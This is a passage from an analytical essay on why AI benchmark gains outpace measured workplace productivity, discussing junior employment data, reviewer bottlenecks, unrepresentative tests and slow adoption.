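Coding activity is therefore a poor measure of finished work. The extra code might have improved each release, which a count of releases would miss. But better releases should lead more people to download the software, unless users are slow to notice the improvements.

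### Young workers' jobs

Employment figures seem to offer a simpler check, because companies should need fewer junior workers if AI can do their work. In an August 2026 update to Stanford's "Canaries" study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

AI may well have caused some of this gap. But employers also hire fewer people when customers buy less, or when higher interest rates make expansion expensive. Remote work might also reduce the hiring of beginners if they are harder to train at a distance. All three could affect software and office jobs more than others, and those are also the jobs that AI does best.

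A pause in hiring reduces employment most among young workers, whatever the reason for the pause. Suppose a firm has 100 analysts, 20 of them under 26. In a normal year, 5 of the 20 turn 26 or leave, and 5 new graduates replace them. If the firm hires no graduates for a year, the number under 26 falls by 25%, although the firm has lost at most 5% of its analysts.

People who attribute the gap to AI can reasonably reply that the study compares exposed jobs with less exposed ones, so a general downturn would explain the gap only if it hit exposed jobs harder. Researchers can test this by comparing young people in different jobs at the same firm, where interest rates are the same and demand is much the same. They can also check whether the gap is as large in exposed jobs that people do on site. If the gap remains in both comparisons, AI becomes a much more likely cause.

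But even a gap caused entirely by AI would be weak evidence of what AI can do. A company may stop hiring graduates because its managers expect next year's model to do the work. The figures then measure the managers' expectations, and the company may have to start hiring again if the model disappoints. The figures can also understate what AI can do. If AI makes reports cheaper, customers may order more, and the company may keep all its analysts even though a model now writes most first drafts.

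### Why work lags behind the tests

Workplace evidence and benchmarks both show AI improving. OpenAI's agents succeeded more often in July than in January, and its researchers gave them longer and more complex tasks. Workplace gains lag behind benchmark gains when they are measured by whether people can use the finished product, or by the number of releases instead of the amount of code.

Unrepresentative tests explain part of the gap between test scores and workplace results. Brand and Burnham note that GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents all give the AI one fixed set of instructions and no chance to ask what the client meant. The tasks are also separate from a company's wider policies and strategy. If these differences matter, models should do worse on real assignments even when people use them fully and have time to check the results. This happened at Epoch AI and in the study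 by Kirgis and colleagues, where neither a backlog of unread work nor reluctant staff could have caused the failures.

A shortage of reviewers could explain a gap like the one between coding activity and releases. Suppose an office used to produce and approve 20 drafts a week. With AI it produces 56 (180% more) but approves only 26 (30% more). The office needs more reviewers if the other 30 drafts are still unread, but a better model if the manager read and rejected them. Approvals are the same in both cases, so the office has to log rejected and unread drafts separately. Without such a log, the figures from Demirer and colleagues fit either explanation.

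The parts of a job that AI doesn't speed up also limit the gain. If AI makes half of an analyst's work ten times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, she finishes the whole job only 1.8 times as fast. OpenAI similarly says that in research, the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of people's time. Brand and Burnham expect that high benchmark scores would lead to more delegating and checking, and less doing, before they led to whole jobs disappearing.

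Slow adoption is the easiest explanation to test, because a company can compare staff who use AI heavily with those who don't. Even at OpenAI, the median researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026, so other employers may take much longer to adopt them. But slow adoption doesn't explain the doubts at Anthropic about Opus 4.5, since most of the 18 people in that survey were among the company's 30 heaviest users of Claude Code. Nine of them said the model had at least doubled their productivity, and none thought it could fully do a junior colleague's job.
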